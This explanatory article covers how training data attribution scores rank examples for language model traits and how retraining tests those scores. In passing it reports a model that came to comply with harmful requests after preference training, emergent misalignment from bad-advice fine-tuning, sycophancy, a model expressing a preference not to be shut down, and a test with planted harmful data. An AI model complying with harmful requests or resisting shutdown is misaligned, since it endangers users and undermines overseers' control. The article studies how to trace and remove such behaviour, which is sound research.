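# Testing influence estimates for language model traits by retraining

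## What does an influence estimate for a trait claim?

Training data attribution estimates how much individual training examples contributed to a model's behavior. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, which generate text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers want to explain both single outputs of these models and their traits, which are behavioral tendencies that appear across many prompts, such as refusing requests, telling users that their feelings are valid, or giving harmful advice.

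A language model acquires its behavior in stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it to reproduce example responses to prompts. In preference training, they give it an accepted and a rejected response to each prompt and train it to favor the accepted one, using methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that went through pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens rich in code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good responses. The data for every stage is public, so outsiders can search the training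 examples for the origin of a behavior. Researchers who need to fine-tune many times often use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small low-rank change to them.

Developers want attribution for traits because training can produce behavior that nobody asked for. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model learned during DPO to comply with certain harmful requests that it had previously refused. The researchers filtered out the data points they held responsible and trained again, and the behavior fell significantly. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found that safety-relevant values in an Olmo 3 model rose during SFT but fell during DPO. It argues that such changes are worth studying because anyone who can predict them from the data understands why they happen and can keep them from happening again.

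### The counterfactual

An attribution method gives each training example an influence score, which predicts how a measured behavior would differ if the example had been absent from training or had carried a different weight. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's predictions would change without a given training point. The direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining, in which one deletes an example, trains again and measures the difference. Doing this for each of *n* examples takes *n* further training runs. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of work on models with up to 52 billion parameters, calls repeated retraining prohibitively expensive.

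An influence estimate makes no definite prediction until someone specifies what to measure and what to change. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) defines influence relative to a behavior, an intervention on the example, and a training process that produces the counterfactual model. For a chat model that tells upset users that their feelings are valid, the behavior could be the probability of one such reply, or the share of such replies over a hundred prompts. The intervention could delete a training dialogue or double its weight. The process could be a complete rerun of SFT or a brief update to the finished model. Rankings based on different choices may disagree and still both be correct, since they estimate different quantities. A score for SFT data also takes the pretrained model as given, so it covers only what the dialogue added to that model.

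Randomness complicates the counterfactual further. Training usually involves random starting values and a random order of examples, so two runs on identical data yield different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore define the target as how the distribution of outputs over many training runs depends on the dataset. The effect of deleting one example among thousands can easily be too small to detect against the effect of reshuffling. For that reason, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) cautions that agreement with leave-one-out retraining does not guarantee that a method retrieves better examples. Averaging over runs reduces this noise. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained twelve models for each altered dataset, combining four random initializations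 with three data orders.

### Resemblance, local effect and removal

Someone reading a list of high-scoring examples can easily confuse three claims. The first is that an example resembles the trait, as a dialogue does when the assistant validates a user's feelings. The second is that the example raises the trait locally, meaning that slightly more weight on it in training would make the finished model show the trait slightly more. The third and most demanding claim is that deleting a set of such examples and retraining would make the model show the trait less.

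Even for simple facts, the text that most resembles a claim can differ from the text with the largest local effect. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, gave an 8-billion-parameter model factual prompts and retrieved sentences for each from a pool of 19.6 million. They then took a single further training step on a retrieved sentence and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. Sentences that state the fact raised that probability by 0.52% on average. Sentences ranked highest by the paper's gradient-based method, TrackStar, raised it by 0.90%, although for about half of the facts none of TrackStar's top ten stated the fact. Some influential passages reinforced general expectations, such as which names go with which nationalities. The experiment measures only local effect, because it added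 a step to a finished model. Retraining a model of that size would have taken too much compute.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) give one reason for the mismatch in *Under the Influence*. A training example may score highly because it shares some other feature with the query that merely occurs alongside the property of interest. For example, a reply that comforts a grieving user has a polite tone and a typical length and addresses the user as "you", but so do thousands of dialogues that don't validate anyone's feelings.

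Influence scores describe only what a tiny change in a training example's weight would do, so *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) labels the two ends of its ranking "supposedly helpful" and "supposedly harmful". Removal sets the weights of many examples to zero at once and trains to completion on the rest. It can change nothing even when the local effect is real, for instance because the remaining examples teach the same thing.

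### Deriving the influence function

An influence function is a formula for the local effect, and it follows from ordinary calculus. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the training examples and $\theta$ the vector of the model's parameters. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on example $z$; for a language model it is usually the negative log-probability of the example's text. Training seeks the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss

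$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta).$$

Now add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to one example $z$ and minimize again:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \left[ R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta) \right].$$

Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the original problem. Setting $\epsilon = 1/n$ is equivalent to adding a second copy of $z$ to the dataset, and setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ is equivalent to deleting $z$, because the extra term cancels its existing weight in the average.

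At a minimum the gradient $\nabla$, the vector of slopes with respect to each parameter, equals zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Write $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ for the change in the parameters, and $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves around $\hat\theta$. A first-order expansion of the equation around $\hat\theta$ gives

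$$0 \approx \nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) + \left[ H + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta) \right] \Delta.$$

The first term is zero, because $\hat\theta$ minimizes $R$. The term $\epsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta)\Delta$ is the product of two small quantities, $\epsilon$ and $\Delta$, so the derivation drops it. Solving for $\Delta$ leaves

$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

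The parameters move by minus the inverse Hessian times the example's gradient, in proportion to the added weight. Let $f(\theta)$ be any differentiable quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular reply. By the chain rule, its rate of change as $\epsilon$ grows from zero is

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta),$$

where $\top$ turns a column vector into a row, so that the product is a single number. That number is the influence of $z$ on $f$. The predicted change in $f$ from deleting $z$ is $-\frac{1}{n} I_f(z)$.

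The negative gradient of the loss gives the direction in which more weight on $z$ pulls the parameters. The inverse Hessian scales that pull, making it weaker in directions where the average loss curves more steeply, because the other examples hold the parameters in place there. Koh and Liang describe this effect as "resistance". The gradient of $f$ converts the resulting movement into a change in the behavior. The order of multiplication also makes the method practical. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains that one can compute $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}$ once and then multiply it by the gradient of every training example, which takes little computation per example and no retraining.

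The meaning of the sign depends on $f$. If $f$ measures how strongly a model shows a trait, a positive influence means that extra weight on the example strengthens the trait. If $f$ is the loss on a test example, a positive influence means that extra weight makes the prediction worse. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) follows this second convention. The derivation requires that training has reached a unique minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Neural networks generally meet neither condition, so for them the formula approximates something more local than retraining.

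### A worked example

Even in a model with one parameter, an influence function can mispredict the effect of removing a data point, because it extrapolates from a small change in the point's weight. Let the data be 1, 2, 3 and 10, and let the loss be $\frac{1}{2}(z - \theta)^2$. The mean minimizes the average loss, so $\hat\theta = 4$. The gradient of the loss at the point 10 is $\theta - z = 4 - 10 = -6$, and the Hessian is 1. If $f$ is $\theta$ itself, the influence of the point 10 is $-1 \times (-6) = 6$. Deleting the point corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/4$, so the influence function predicts a shift of $-1.5$, from 4 to 2.5. The actual mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, a shift of $-2$.

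The exact solution for any weight shows where the missing half went:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \frac{4 + 10\epsilon}{1 + \epsilon}.$$

This is a curve, and the influence function is its slope at $\epsilon = 0$. At $\epsilon = -1/4$, the tangent line gives 2.5, while the curve gives 2. The whole error comes from the term the derivation dropped. Deleting the point 10 also removes a quarter of the loss's curvature, so the estimate changes by $-1.5 / 0.75 = -2$ instead of $-1.5$.

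When one point in a thousand is deleted, the same formula errs by only a tenth of a percent. But trait experiments often delete a large share of the data together. For a mean, summing the individual predictions for a deleted fifth of the data understates the true shift by a fifth, however large the dataset. The ranking is more accurate than the magnitudes. In the example, the predicted effect of deleting each of the four points is exactly three quarters of the true effect, so the formula ranks the points correctly. A correct ranking is not guaranteed for a neural network.

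### Why a trait is a harder target than one completion

Attribution for language models often starts from a single completion. Grosse and colleagues studied a reply in which an assistant, asked to consent to being shut down, said it would prefer to continue existing. The log-probability of a fixed text like this is differentiable, so it can serve as $f$ directly. But the training data that influences one text may not influence the tendency behind it. For their 810-million-parameter model, the most influential sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but otherwise had little to do with it; for the 52-billion-parameter model, they were related in theme. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that conditioning on a single example biases attribution toward wording. No single sentence represents sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing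 with the user, because a model can flatter in many ways.

A trait is a rate or an average over many prompts and many sampled responses. Paulo and colleagues used a typical procedure to study emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. They used LoRA to fine-tune models on about 5,900 examples of bad advice in one field, such as careers. They then sampled ten completions from each model for each of 44 prompts, and a second language model, the judge, graded each completion from 0 to 9. The trait is the share of completions that score below 3, which was about 45% after training on the career advice. With 440 completions, the sampling of responses alone can give that figure a standard error of up to 2.4 percentage points, before any variation between training runs. The prompts, the judge and the threshold are also part of the trait's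 definition, although Paulo and colleagues report the same qualitative results with a slightly different threshold and with average scores.

A rate of this kind has no usable gradient. If the parameters change slightly and the random draws stay the same, the model will almost always produce the same 440 texts, so the count will not change. When a token does change, the count may jump. The expected rate over all possible completions does vary smoothly, but there are too many completions to enumerate. Researchers therefore replace $f$ with a differentiable proxy. Paulo and colleagues weight the gradients of sampled completions by their judge scores. Luo and colleagues, who study abstention (declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer), use the average log-likelihood of the target responses to 300 queries. After retraining, they instead measure the share of unanswerable questions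 on which the model abstains.

The stand-in and the trait can change by very different amounts. Suppose that extra weight on some example raises the probability of a particular abstaining reply from one in a million to one in a thousand. The log-probability rises by about 6.9, which is a very large gain, but the model will still give that reply only once in a thousand attempts. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that the definition of influence has a related problem, because changes in a model's parameters do not necessarily track changes in its behavior.

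## How are training examples scored for a trait?

A selector is any method that ranks training examples for a trait. It needs something to represent the trait, such as a set of responses or a written description, and a way to compare each training example with it. Influence functions compare gradients. Selectors that need less compute compare the model's internal activations or have a second model grade the text of each example. Some scores estimate what would happen if the training data changed, while others only measure resemblance.

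### A gradient for the trait

The simplest differentiable stand-in for a trait is the average log-likelihood of responses that show it. Kowal and colleagues sample responses from the fine-tuned model, have a judge model rate them for the trait, and average the log-likelihood gradients of the highest-rated ones. The resulting vector points toward parameters that make those responses more probable. But much of what makes them probable is unrelated to the trait. They are written in grammatical English, follow the format of a chat reply, and may all give advice, so training examples that teach these things will also score well.

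To cancel the common features, Paulo and colleagues contrast good and bad answers to the same question. From the judge's score $r_{q,i}$ for each of the ten completions $y_{q,i}$ to a question $x_q$, where a high score means an aligned answer, they subtract the question's mean score $\bar r_q$, and they use the differences as weights. With the sign chosen so that the result points toward misalignment, the trait gradient is

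$$g = \sum_{q}\sum_{i=1}^{10} (\bar r_q - r_{q,i})\, \nabla \log p(y_{q,i} \mid x_q).$$

If four completions score 1 and six score 8, the mean is 5.2, so each misaligned completion gets a weight of 4.2 and each aligned one a weight of −2.8. The weights sum to zero (4 × 4.2 = 6 × 2.8), so any component that all ten gradients share cancels, leaving the difference between the gradients of the misaligned and aligned completions.

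This contrast has a second advantage, which comes from a standard identity in reinforcement learning. The identity gives the gradient of the expected score over everything the model might write:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla p(y) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(y)\, \nabla \log p(y)\right],$$

because $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$. A weighted average over samples estimates the right-hand side, and subtracting the mean leaves its expected direction unchanged. The target is therefore the average judge score itself, where the log-likelihood of a few chosen responses is only a substitute for it. Ten samples per question give a noisy estimate, however, and a question whose ten completions all get the same score contributes nothing. A trait that the model always or never shows on the chosen prompts has no gradient under this method.

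Paulo and colleagues built their trait gradient from the same 44 questions they later used to measure misalignment, which could have produced a ranking tuned to those questions. When they built the gradient from only 22 of the questions, the ranking worked about as well on the full set.

For preference data, the training loss already contrasts two responses. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire wanted to explain why OLMo 2 complied with harmful requests when the user added a formatting constraint, such as a 50-word limit. For 150 such prompts, they paired a harmful response, marked as accepted, with a harmless one, marked as rejected. They used the gradient of the DPO loss on these pairs to represent the behavior, and gave high scores to training pairs whose gradients aligned with it.

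### From two gradients to a score

Once the trait has a gradient, the comparison that takes the least compute is its dot product with the gradient of an example's loss, without the Hessian. One training step on an example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta \nabla L(z)$, so to first order it changes the target $f$ by $-\eta\, \nabla f \cdot \nabla L(z)$. The dot product therefore predicts only how one further step on $z$ would change $f$ in the finished model. TracIn, an earlier method, combines these dot products over checkpoints saved during training.

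A dot product grows with the length of the training gradient, so an example on which the model makes large errors can score highly for almost any target. Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of both gradients and keeps only the angle between them. Paulo and colleagues used it for most of their comparisons between models, at the final checkpoint only, because it is much faster than estimating curvature. The division discards how far an example would move the model, so cosine similarity can rank examples but can't predict the size of their effects.

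The choice of score can change which example ranks first, as a model with two parameters shows. Let the trait gradient be $(1, 1)$, and let the negative loss gradients be $(3, 0)$ for example A and $(0, 1)$ for example B. The dot products with the trait gradient are 3 and 1, so A ranks first. The cosines are both 0.71, so the examples tie. Suppose the average loss curves ten times as steeply along the first parameter as along the second. The influence function then divides A's gradient by ten and gives 0.3 for A and 1 for B, so B ranks first. The dot product and cosine don't account for this curvature, which reflects how quickly the loss on the rest of the data rises as each parameter changes.

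### EK-FAC

Nobody can compute a language model's inverse Hessian exactly. The Hessian of a 7-billion-parameter model has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries and may have zero or negative eigenvalues. Grosse and colleagues replace it with the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters near their trained values and never has negative eigenvalues. They add a small constant $\lambda$, the damping, to every eigenvalue so that the inverse always exists. Older methods approximated the product of this inverse and a gradient by repeated multiplication, often over thousands of steps that each took at least as much computation as a gradient. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) fits a compact approximation of $G$ once and inverts that.

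EK-FAC first assumes that different layers don't interact, which splits $G$ into one block per layer. Even a block is too big. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, and its block has 256 trillion entries. The second step uses the structure of a layer's gradient. For a single token, this gradient is the product of the layer's input vector $a$ and the vector $s$ of gradients at the layer's output. If $a$ and $s$ were statistically independent, the block would factor into two small matrices:

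$$G_\ell \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[s s^\top].$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. In the example, $A$ and $S$ together have 32 million entries. To apply the inverse, one arranges the gradient as a matrix $V$ with the same shape as the weights and computes $S^{-1} V A^{-1}$.

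The third step partly corrects for the crude independence assumption. The eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ together define a set of directions in the layer's weight space. The factored approximation sets the curvature along each direction to the product of an eigenvalue of $A$ and an eigenvalue of $S$. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one as the average squared size of the gradient's component in that direction. It computes these gradients on text sampled from the model and sums them over all the tokens of a sequence, so the measured curvature includes some of the dependence between tokens that the factored approximation leaves out. To score an example, EK-FAC expresses the trait gradient in these directions, divides each component by its measured curvature plus $\lambda$, rotates the result back, and takes its dot product with the example's gradient.

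The score is a prediction of what would happen if an example's weight changed slightly, provided that layers interact little and the directions are roughly right. In practice, researchers also leave out part of the network. Grosse and colleagues scored only the multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately, and treated the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, as fixed. Kowal and colleagues did the reverse, because attention layers performed similarly and took less memory. Paulo and colleagues computed gradients only for the LoRA weights.

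After the fit, most of the computation goes into the gradient of every candidate training example. Over a whole pretraining corpus, this would take as much computation as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues reduced it in two ways. One was to select 10,000 candidates for each query by word overlap, which misses the abstract connections one might hope to find. The other was to compress hundreds of query gradients so that they fit in memory together, then compare each training gradient with all of them in one pass. Fine-tuning sets are small enough to score in full.

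### TRAK and TrackStar

TRAK reduces the problem to logistic regression, for which statisticians have long had an accurate formula for the effect of deleting a data point. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, start by choosing as the target the log-odds of the correct answer,

$$f = \log \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives it. The usual training loss, $-\log p$, equals $\log(1 + e^{-f})$, which is the loss of a logistic regression with output $f$. If $f$ were linear in the parameters, training would be a logistic regression whose input features are the gradients of $f$. TRAK makes that approximation around the trained model. Log-odds also keep responding where probabilities saturate. When $p$ goes from 0.99 to 0.999, the log-probability rises by only 0.009 and the log-odds by 2.3.

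The regression still has one feature per model parameter. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that shrinks it to $k$ numbers, and a theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that such a projection roughly preserves dot products. Let $\phi(z)$ be the projected gradient for the target, $\phi_i$ the one for training example $i$, $\Phi$ the matrix with all the $\phi_i$ as its rows, and $p_i$ the model's probability for the correct answer on example $i$. The score is

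$$\tau_i = \phi(z)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i\, (1 - p_i).$$

The middle matrix replaces the inverse Hessian and has only $k \times k$ entries. The last factor shrinks the scores of examples that the model already predicts confidently, since they have little effect on the parameters.

Training runs differ by chance in ways the data cannot explain, so TRAK averages its terms over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data. This is expensive for anyone who can afford to train a large model only once. Finally, TRAK sets small scores to zero, assuming that each prediction depends on few training examples. That assumption may suit an image classifier, but it looks doubtful for a trait, since Grosse and colleagues found that the influence on a language model's completions spreads over many sequences.

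TrackStar (Chang and colleagues) corrects gradients for the optimizer's scaling and for curvature, projects them randomly, and takes the cosine between them. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides an open-source implementation in a library that stores gradients on disk and runs across many machines. Paulo and colleagues used this implementation to compute their scores, after shrinking each module's gradients with a 256-dimensional random projection.

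### Probes and activation differences

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, called an activation. Representation-based selectors treat a trait as a direction in this space. In the probe built by Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model first writes responses that would score +5 and −5 on a rubric for the trait, for instance replies that do and don't call the user's feelings valid. Logistic regression then finds the weight vector $w$ that best separates the activations of the two groups. The score of a training document $x$ is

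$$s(x) = \hat w^\top (h(x) - \mu),$$

where $\hat w$ is $w$ scaled to length one, $h(x)$ is the document's average activation and $\mu$ is the average over all training documents.

The score measures how strongly the document expresses whatever separates the synthetic groups. It doesn't account for the loss or for how the model learns, so a document can score highly even if the model would gain nothing from it. The method also assumes that a direction learned from invented replies keeps its meaning on real training data, much of which may be code or mathematics. Subtracting $\mu$ shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking, but it matters when comparing whole datasets. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scores training data along a direction for sycophancy and centers the scores in this way, so the average training example scores zero. For preference pairs, it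 subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. A positive average means that the objective favors sycophancy, not just that the data contains sycophantic text.

Goodfire's researchers use a similar subtraction on whole vectors, and they derive the trait direction from the model's own change in behavior. For a prompt on which the model behaved differently before and after DPO, they run both responses through the pre-DPO model. They subtract the average activation of the pre-DPO response from that of the post-DPO response to get the "behavior difference vector". For each training pair, they subtract the activation of the rejected response from that of the accepted response. The pair's score is the cosine similarity between this difference and the behavior difference vector. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the subtraction removes most of the topic's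 effect on the activations.

To find suitable prompts, they generated 8,000 harmful requests and sampled 100 responses to each from both models, with and without a formatting constraint. They kept the 150 requests that drew harmful answers only from the post-DPO model and only with the constraint, then averaged the difference vectors for these requests into one probe. As a check, they added the probe to the activations of the pre-DPO model, which then began to comply with harmful requests, again only when a constraint was present. This shows that the direction controls the behavior, but it does not show whether the training pairs aligned with that direction produced the behavior.

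Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no rejected responses to subtract, so Rosser and Lee adapted the idea by comparing the model's activations before and after SFT. They averaged the change in activations over queries that elicit the trait, then scored each document by how far its own change went in that average direction. This version needs a finished fine-tuned model, whereas a plain probe can rank data before training.

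Activation differences can help predict the effects of training without simulating it. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used dot products with the activation differences of preference pairs to predict how DPO would change the values of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741. However, these predictions were for an entire dataset, and selecting training examples requires ranking individual examples correctly.

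### Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues combine a trait direction with an influence function. Let $v$ be the direction and $a_\ell(x)$ the activation at layer $\ell$ on a test input $x$. Concept Influence replaces the output target with $f_v(x) = v \cdot a_\ell(x)$, the strength of the concept in the activation, and leaves the rest of the formula alone:

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla f_v(x)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z).$$

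The score makes a counterfactual prediction about an internal quantity, the model's activation along $v$. That prediction applies to behavior only if a stronger activation makes the model show the trait more.

The same paper derives cheaper scores from this formula by a chain of simplifications. First it replaces $H$ with the identity matrix, which ignores the resistance of the other training data. Next it assumes that an update which changes the activations on the training text changes those on the test text in just the same way. This leaves the dot product of $v$ with the negative loss gradient at the activations, which points roughly from the model's own current response toward the training response. Substituting that difference gives a score called Projection Difference:

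$$v \cdot \left[ a(x, y) - a(x, y') \right],$$

where $x$ is now the training prompt, $y$ is the training response and $y'$ is the model's own. Dropping $y'$ as well leaves the Vector Filter, which is essentially a probe score.

Kowal and colleagues describe the gradient-free scores as first-order approximations of Concept Influence. The second simplification is a strong one, because what a model learns from one text may not transfer unchanged to another. Their measurements suggest that the approximation loses something important. Scores based on a direction correlated more with each other than the gradient-free ones did with ordinary influence functions, and they conclude that the two families capture different notions of influence. Dropping $y'$ creates another problem, because the Vector Filter will favor examples that match what the model already writes, which would teach it little.

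Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduce another hybrid, RepT, in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*. They argue that parameter gradients spread the effect of one example too thinly over billions of weights. RepT joins the activation at the last token of the prompt to the loss gradient with respect to the activation at the first token of the response, and compares examples by the cosine similarity of these combined vectors. In a test on a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on data with planted harmful examples, 99.6% of the 100 examples RepT ranked highest were planted, compared with 5.6% for an influence function. A method can do well on this test by recognizing harmful text, and the researchers did not retrain the model to check whether the ranked examples mattered in proportion to their scores.

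### Judges and classifiers

The most direct way to score training examples for a trait is to have a language model read and grade each one. Rosser and Lee gave Gemini 3 Flash a description of the trait and had it score every training document from −5 to 5. They adjusted the prompt on a sample of 100 documents, using a stronger model's scores as the reference. They told the judge to ignore the topic, look for indirect signals such as deference to the user or avoidance of disagreement, and give 0 to ordinary helpful answers. Only the rubric changed between traits, although these signals fit a trait like validating feelings better than one like using bold text. For preference data, Goodfire's researchers had GPT-5-mini rate the toxicity of both responses from 0 to 100 and ranked the pairs by the difference.

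A judge grades examples using its assumptions about training, without seeing the model that will be trained, so it gives the same ranking for every model. Gradient scores depend on the model. When Paulo and colleagues scored the same advice with different models, the rankings of automotive advice correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 for most pairs of models, and some correlations for career and educational advice were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Unless the differences between models are only noise in the scores, a judge that reads only the text cannot reproduce them.

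Safety classifiers can't rank examples by label if they label all of them unsafe. Paulo and colleagues ran into this with WildGuard, a model that labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, when it labeled all of their bad-advice examples unsafe. They had to rank the examples by the log-probability of the label instead, which nobody had calibrated for that purpose. The gradient-based ranking of the same examples is fairly easy to interpret at its extremes. One of the ten career replies with the highest EK-FAC scores recommends explaining a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the ten lowest suggests an introductory course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Yet a judge's ratings of the examples for wrongness and overconfidence correlated only moderately with the influence scores.

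### What scoring costs

Goodfire reports that scoring the 378,000 preference pairs used to train OLMo 2 cost about $30 for the probe (12 hours on an H100 graphics processor), $320 for the gradient method (128 hours) and $500 in fees for the judge. The gradient method was a cheaper form of an existing technique called LESS, with a LoRA trained on 5% of the data and gradients projected to 8,192 dimensions. The $30 doesn't include building the probe, which required generating and grading about 3.2 million responses (100 to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without the constraint, from each of two models). That is more than four times as many responses as the judge read to score the entire training set. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts selected through this process, so the comparison between it and the probe is fair, but the judge didn't need this step.

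Kowal and colleagues timed their methods on 1,000 training examples. The Vector Filter took 57 seconds, Projection Difference 142 seconds, and influence functions and Concept Influence nearly 1,200 seconds each, excluding the time to fit the curvature. Projection Difference is slower than the Vector Filter because the model must first generate its own response to every training prompt.

How the methods rank by cost also depends on the number of traits studied. Rosser and Lee's EK-FAC run took about two hours on eight H200 processors for 25,000 documents. Most of that time went into the curvature fit, which is the same for every trait, whereas a judge has to reread the whole dataset for each new rubric. In their experiments, the judge was the most expensive selector and EK-FAC the second most expensive, but retraining the model to test the rankings took more time and money than any of the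 scoring.

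## How does retraining without the top-ranked examples test a score?

Top-ranked removal deletes the highest-scoring examples, retrains the model and measures whether it shows less of the trait, as it should if those examples cause it. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, ran an early test of this kind on diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise from a random pattern. For each of 50 generated images, they scored the training images with TRAK, deleted the 200, 500 or 1,000 with the highest scores, and retrained.

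A generative model has no single output to compare before and after retraining. Georgiev and colleagues therefore took a half-finished image, completed it 5,000 times with the original model and 5,000 times with the retrained model used for part of the process, and measured the distance between the two sets. They subtracted the distance measured after retraining on the same data, so that ordinary differences between training runs would not count as an effect. Removing the training images that TRAK ranked highest changed the distribution more than removing those that looked most like the generated image.

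That experiment concerned the sources of particular images. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2024) instead attributed properties of a whole model, such as the demographic diversity of the faces it generates. Such properties are closer to traits, because researchers measure them over many samples and can predict whether a deletion will raise or lower them.

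### The procedure

For a trait of a language model, the test has six steps:

1. Fix the starting checkpoint and the training recipe, train on the full dataset, and measure the trait.
2. Score every training example with the selector.
3. Delete the top *k* percent.
4. Train again from the same starting checkpoint with the same recipe.
5. Measure the trait on prompts that played no part in the scoring.
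6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 after deleting an equal number of examples at random. This is the random-removal baseline.

Retraining has to start from the checkpoint saved before the model trained on the data in question, because a model that has already learned from the deleted examples keeps what it learned.

Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, state the criterion formally. Let $B$ be the measured behavior, $D$ the dataset, $S$ the deleted examples and $\xi$ the random seed. The effect of the removal is

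$$\tau(S) = \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[B(\theta_{D,\xi}) - B(\theta_{D \setminus S,\xi})\right],$$

where $\theta_{D,\xi}$ is the model trained on $D$ with seed $\xi$. A ranking is "removal faithful" if $\tau$ is larger for the top of the ranking than for random subsets of the same size and, ideally, larger than for the bottom. The definition depends on the training recipe, so a ranking can pass under one recipe and fail under another.

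An experiment by Rosser and Lee shows why the baseline is necessary. They trained a model on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, and it gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. The rate fell to 12.2% when they retrained without the half of the data that EK-FAC ranked highest, but it also fell to 13.9% when they removed a random half. Most of the drop therefore came from deleting that much data, not from the ranking.

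Held-out prompts matter most when the selector uses the evaluation prompts to build its target. Paulo and colleagues tried scoring with only half of their questions. They also computed scores from one category, such as questions about everyday interpersonal problems, and measured misalignment on the others. The rankings still predicted the results, though slightly better when the categories matched.

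### What the further controls rule out

A retraining test needs several seeds and data orders, because chance differences between training runs can be larger than the effect of a deletion. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared leave-one-out scores between runs that differed only in initialization, data order or batch size, and found average correlations of at most 0.15. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) likewise found that this noise often hides the influence of a single example. Deleting a large group has a larger effect, but the noise remains, so Paulo and colleagues trained twelve models per condition.

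Researchers can also use the same seeds for both conditions, so that part of the noise cancels, but deleting one example normally changes every later batch. *LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a compressed form of influence function, avoided this problem in its leave-one-out test by shrinking the affected batch from eight examples to seven and keeping all the others the same.

Deleting data from a run with a fixed number of passes also reduces the number of gradient steps. Paulo and colleagues trained for one pass over 5,900 examples in batches of 16, which takes about 369 steps. Without a fifth of the data, it takes 295. The random-removal baseline loses the same number of steps, so comparing top-ranked with random removal is fair, but comparing either with the full-data model is not. To equalize the steps, Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples and got almost the same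 results. Repetition gives the remaining examples more weight, so it is not entirely neutral.

The step count matters far more for models trained on a small part of the data. One percent of the career-advice data is 59 examples, or four steps, and the learning rate takes ten steps to reach its full value, so the model barely trains, whatever the examples contain. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the data to keep the number of steps constant, the top 1% produced most of the misalignment that the full dataset did, and the bottom 1% produced hardly any.

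If the scores have the right sign, retraining without the lowest-scoring examples should strengthen the trait. In the career-advice experiment, removing the bottom fifth strengthened it by almost 10 percentage points. Removing the top-ranked examples is not enough to test the sign, because a method might just select examples that have a large effect on many behaviors. Removing those would weaken the trait along with the other behaviors, and would still beat the random baseline. Paulo and colleagues also ranked the examples by length and by training loss, two simple properties that influence scores might reflect, and neither ranking predicted the effect of removal.

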